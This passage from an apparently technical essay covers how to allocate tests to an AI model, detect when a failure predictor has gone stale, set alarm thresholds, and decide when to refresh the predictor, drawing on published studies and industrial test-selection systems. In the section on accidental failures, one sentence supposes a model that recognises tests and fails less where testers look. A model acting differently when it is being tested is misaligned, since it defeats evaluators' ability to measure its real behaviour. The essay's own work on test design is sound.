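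Attackers rarely know everything about the defenses they face. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge, though they also show that an attacker can learn enough to attack some simple classifiers without it. Poachers also see little of the patrols. In one of the Ugandan parks, only 111 of the 89,491 observations that rangers recorded were direct encounters with poachers. Xu and colleagues suspected that poachers mostly notice patrols when their snares disappear. Consistent with this, past discoveries of poaching deterred poachers more than past patrol effort did in six of eight comparisons.

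Another simplification in the game is that covering a region catches every failure there. If it catches only half, an attack on A still causes an average loss of 5 even when the testers always cover A, which is more than the loss of 4 from an attack on B. The attacker therefore stays in A, and the testers have no reason to move tests to B. With these losses, randomising reduces the average loss only when tests catch more than 60% of failures in the region they cover.

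Moving to another region may also carry a penalty for the attacker. If the penalty for moving from A to B is 4 or more, the attacker gains nothing by moving, and the testers can always cover A. If it is 2, the testers can cover A slightly less than 6/7 of the time. The attacker then does slightly better by staying in A, and the expected loss is about 1.43, half of what it was without the penalty. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer faced a similar limit, since a disguise with a penalty of more than 20 points wasn't worth making.

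Accidental failures don't move in response to tests. A customer asking about refunds doesn't choose the question based on what testers have checked. A patch can shift failures to untested inputs, but nobody chooses where they go. Suppose one accidental failure occurs per round, equally often in A and B. Always covering A gives an average loss of 2 per round, compared with 2.86 for the 5/7 strategy. For accidental failures, testers therefore do better to follow the ranking, apart from the random tests they need to check the predictor. A model that can recognise tests is an exception, because its failures may become rarer wherever testers look, even without an attacker.

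## Noticing decay and refreshing the predictor

An outdated predictor still produces scores, and testers who follow it still find some failures. To notice the decay, they have to compare the tests it chose with tests it didn't choose, and repeat the comparison because the target model and its users keep changing.

### A random control sample in every round

In each round, testers reserve some of their tests for inputs drawn at random from current traffic, regardless of the predictor's scores. They judge the answers as usual and record which of these inputs the predictor would have flagged. They need a new sample each time because developers may have trained the model on failures from the last one, and because an old sample lacks questions that users have only recently started asking.

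*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of tests, drawn from core tasks and past failures, whenever the model version, the prompts or the document collection changes. Because the inputs stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the system or from chance. But past failures don't represent ordinary traffic, so the set can't replace the random sample.

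Testers should check the predictor's scores against the control sample before training the predictor on it. They can then add the sample's results to the training data, which would otherwise be selectively labelled, with few unflagged inputs.

### What each measurement reveals

Testers should track the lift, the calibration and the failure rate among unflagged inputs. The table starts with the earlier two-group example, before the update, and shows four possible outcomes.

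| | Share flagged | Failures, flagged | Failures, unflagged | Lift | Predicted ÷ actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Users ask more risky questions | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Model becomes twice as reliable | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Model's weaknesses move | 10% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Users ask a new kind of question | 10% | 5% | 0.3% | 6.5 | 0.8 |

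A fall in lift doesn't always mean the predictor has decayed, because lift also falls when users ask more risky questions, as in the railway's week of storms.

Overall calibration can also mislead. An even improvement in the model does little harm, while a shift in its weaknesses ruins the predictor's ranking, but in both cases the predictor predicts about twice as many failures as occur. Testers can tell the two cases apart by checking calibration separately for flagged and unflagged inputs. When the weaknesses have moved, the predictor predicts ten times the actual number of failures among flagged inputs and only a third of the actual number among unflagged ones.

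In the last row, the unflagged failure rate triples although the model hasn't changed. Users have started asking something that the predictor wrongly scores as safe. Testers can run an earlier control sample on the current version to rule out a change in the model. If those inputs still fail at the old rate, the new questions are the more likely cause.

### Setting the alarm

The unflagged failure rate takes the most tests to measure. In 3,000 random tests on unflagged inputs, testers expect 3 failures at a rate of 0.1% and 9 at a rate of 0.3%. Counts of rare failures closely follow the Poisson distribution,

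P(k failures) = e^−m · m^k / k!,

where m is the expected number. If testers raise an alarm at 7 or more failures, they have a 3.4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the rise. An alarm at 5 or more would catch it 95% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm would be 18%.

| Rise in the unflagged failure rate | Random tests on unflagged inputs | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the rise |
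|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 300 | 2 or more | 3.7% | 80% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 3,000 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 79% |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 10,000 | 17 or more | 2.7% | 78% |
| 0.01% to 0.03% | 30,000 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 79% |
| 0.001% to 0.003% | 300,000 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 79% |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, the sample has to be ten times larger. For a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, noticing a threefold rise would take 3 million tests. A predictor can reduce the number of tests needed to find such failures, but not the number needed to notice the rise.

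Testers can get a warning with fewer tests by tracking the failure rate on flagged inputs. If that rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the expected number of failures in 100 tests falls from 5 to 0.5. An alarm triggered by one failure or none would catch this drop 91% of the time, with a 3.7% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 5%. The drop might mean that a fix has worked everywhere or that the failures have moved to other inputs, so it is a good reason to test a larger control sample.

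Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A 3.4% chance in each monthly round gives about a 34% chance of at least one in a year. Testers can draw a second sample before acting on an alarm, or use a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes. The method calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the upper limit for the original rate plus a tolerance. The limits are wide enough to keep the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period, however often testers check.

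But the average includes all the old results. If the rate was 0.1% for 100,000 tests and then triples to 0.3%, the average reaches only 0.2% after another 100,000. Testers should therefore restart the calculation at each release.

### Alarms that don't need checked answers

Checking answers can take a long time. Software bugs can take from a day to more than 11 years to be found, according to earlier work cited in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023). Median delays are mostly around 90 days or less, so researchers often use a 90-day waiting period.

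Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan developed an alarm that needs no labels after release. They train a second model, a failure predictor, to estimate the first model's errors. On labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the estimated error that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. After release, they track only the share of inputs whose estimated error exceeds the cut-off, and sound the alarm if that share rises significantly.

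They tested this on models that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model learned from one state's 2014 data and ran on data from other states and later years. The alarm detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 people after the change began. About 2% of alarms were false. An alarm that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful changes. The error estimates were poor in most of the team's experiments, but poor estimates can still put most large errors above the cut-off.

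The share of flagged inputs depends only on the inputs, so this alarm can't detect a change in how often the model fails on them. When developers retrained the railway assistant in the earlier example, its failure rate on timetable questions tripled, but refund questions still made up 20% of the total, so the alarm would not have gone off. It could also go off when the overall failure rate has fallen. If storms then raised the share of refund questions to 50%, the overall failure rate would be 2.5%, lower than the original 2.8%, but the flagged share would have more than doubled. Amoukou and colleagues guarantee few false alarms only if false flags don't become more common, and a successful fix makes them more common.

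*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this limit in two fields. When only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, all its label-free measures stayed identical. Testers of an updated AI model can do a little better by comparing the old and new versions' answers. This shows them which answers changed, but they still have to check whether the new ones are worse.

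Even alarms that use labels can depend too much on their settings. Chitsazian and colleagues monitored defect predictors for 20 projects, and with the usual settings the alarm went off at almost the same points in every project. Such different projects were unlikely to have changed together, so the researchers made the alarm less sensitive. Testers can check an alarm's settings by running it on a period when they know that nothing changed.

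### Recalibrate, refit, rebuild or test at random

If the failure rates of both groups have changed by about the same factor, testers only need to recalibrate by multiplying the predicted probabilities by that factor, or by adjusting the odds if failures are common. About 20 failures are enough to estimate the factor to within roughly a fifth.

If the lift has fallen and the mix of inputs doesn't explain it, the predictor should keep its features but relearn their weights from the new version's results. A probe on a model's activations needs refitting every time the model is retrained.

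If the refitted predictor still does badly on a fresh control sample, testers should rebuild it with different features. Refitting is likely to fall short when the target has gained a new tool or users have started writing in another language, because the old features may not describe the new failures.

Testers should use random sampling until a predictor has shown a lift clearly above 1 on the new version. They may need random sampling even when some lift remains if they want to estimate the failure rate, as in the two-group example after the update. The random results also give them unbiased data for the next predictor.

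Whether a refresh is worthwhile depends on how much testing remains. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an old model would make. Suppose an outdated predictor finds one failure in 200 tests, and 3,000 random tests would let testers build one that finds a failure in 60. At an overall failure rate of 0.32%, those 3,000 tests would also find about ten failures. Refreshing then finds more failures overall if testers will run more than about 3,500 tests, including the 3,000, before the next update. With 10,000 tests, they would find about 126 failures instead of 50.

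### Calendar, alarm or release date

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that most operators of models that predict failures in computer systems retrain them on a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares scheduled retraining with retraining after an alarm. In the main experiment, a simple classifier processed 10,000 examples, and the correct answers changed halfway through. Each retraining method was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, when newer and older error rates differed by more than chance would explain. The table gives the average accuracy after the change.

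| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly worked better than waiting for an alarm, except when the right answers kept switching back and forth. In that case it did worse, but the difference could be due to chance. With quick retraining and a sudden change, the threshold alarm had used up its whole budget before the change came. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual changes.

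The threshold alarm did badly partly because its threshold was too low. It went off when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the normal error rate was about 24%. By chance alone, the error rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so false alarms were almost inevitable. The result supports calculating the false-alarm rate beforehand more strongly than it counts against alarms in general. Dasari also assumes that every correct answer arrives immediately, which makes the alarms look better than they would in practice.

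Testers of an AI model often know when it changed, but none of these rules uses that date. The three-month advice from defect prediction suits a project that people edit every day, but an AI model usually changes in jumps, when developers release or patch it. Testers should check the predictor at every release and refresh it if needed. A fixed schedule is useful between releases, when users' questions drift gradually, and an alarm helps if a supplier changes a model without telling its customers.

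A refresh also has to finish before the next one is due. In Dasari's slower setting, retraining took 520 steps and the shortest scheduled interval was 500 steps, so every other retraining had to be skipped. If testers need six weeks to refresh a predictor and the model changes every month, the predictor will always be out of date.

Updating the predictor after every result avoids this problem. When Dasari's classifier learned from each example as it arrived, all the rules did about equally well, including never retraining. Sahar and colleagues built a defect predictor that compares each code change with past buggy and clean ones, so updating it only means adding examples to an index. It was about as accurate as the predictors they compared it with and up to 112 times faster. For a patched AI model, though, testers would also have to remove from the index any old failures the patch fixed.

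### Old results and new ones

Refreshing the predictor requires choosing which results to train it on. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) distinguishes training on the full history from training on a sliding window, which drops old data as new data arrive. Old results contain more failures to learn from but describe the current model less well.

Suppose testers want to know how often the model fails on one kind of question. Thousands of old results put the rate at 5%, and they have 100 results from the new version. An estimate from those 100 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so if the update changed the true rate by less than that, the old estimate is probably closer. With 1,000 new results, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the old data are better only if the rate has hardly changed. Since testers don't know beforehand how much the rate changed,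 a sensible compromise is to give old results less weight, much as Jahanshahi and colleagues did with older code changes, and to reduce that weight as new results arrive.

Old data are also useful when earlier conditions return. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) points out that a sliding window can miss seasonal patterns. In November, a predictor for the railway's assistant that was trained only on the last three months will have no examples of winter storms.

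Sometimes the recent record contains hardly any failures. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) studied BMW's self-driving software, the code-quality tool Teamscale and the development platform GitLab, and found that 39% of the failing software tests had no earlier failure on record. They trained a predictor on whether developers had changed a test and a piece of code in the same edit, instead of on past failures. On a scale where random order scores about 0.5 and 1 is nearly perfect, this predictor scored 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for one trained on real failures. When the team randomly flipped more than a tenth of the training labels, the predictor trained on edits did better than the one trained on failures on two of the three projects.

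AI testers could use other models' failures as a substitute, though these would reveal only the difficulties that the models share.

### Test selection in daily use

Software companies already use predictors like this. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a system that chooses which tests to run on each change to the company's code. Engineers trained decision trees on past changes and their test results, and regularly retrain the trees on recent ones. Because some tests fail at random, the engineers rerun failed tests several times when collecting the training data.

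The system runs a third of the tests that depend on the changed code and halves the cost of the testing infrastructure. For more than 99.9% of faulty changes, it still runs at least one test that fails. Facebook also tests all code exhaustively before it reaches users, so a missed bug usually wastes some engineers' time instead of reaching the public. These full runs also show what the predictor missed.

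*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at T-Technologies. Running the 15% of tests with the highest scores caught 95% of failures. The company usually runs only 50 tests per change, or 0.8%, and these caught 26%. On past records, 50 tests had caught about half. One possible reason for the gap is that the predictor was trained on whole days of combined changes but is used on single changes. The company runs all the tests every night, and a dashboard compares the predictor's results with the failures from that run.

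Plyusnin and colleagues found that two months of training data worked best, and that they could delay retraining for up to six months with little loss, except when developers were adding new parts to the program. They still retrain every two weeks.

A full run at T-Technologies takes 202 minutes. AI testers can also rerun a fixed benchmark, but they can't run every question a user might ask, so they have to use their control sample instead of a nightly full run.

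*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) adapts test selection to coding agents whose prompt or language model has changed. It groups tasks so that, within each group, the old version behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It also trains a failure predictor on records of the old version's work, such as how often the agent switched between reading, editing and testing code. It then runs a few tasks from every group on the new version and continues testing, starting with the groups whose predicted risk has risen most.

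This method found the groups that had got worse sooner than random order did, for every dataset and budget that Muse and colleagues tried. It also takes a few tasks from every group, so no group goes completely unchecked. But random order is an easy baseline to beat. Muse and colleagues already know whether the new version solved the tasks they ran, so a fairer comparison would rank the groups by the drop in success on those tasks. Their predictor also learned how the old version behaved when it failed, so a new model that works in a different style could get a higher risk score without failing more often.
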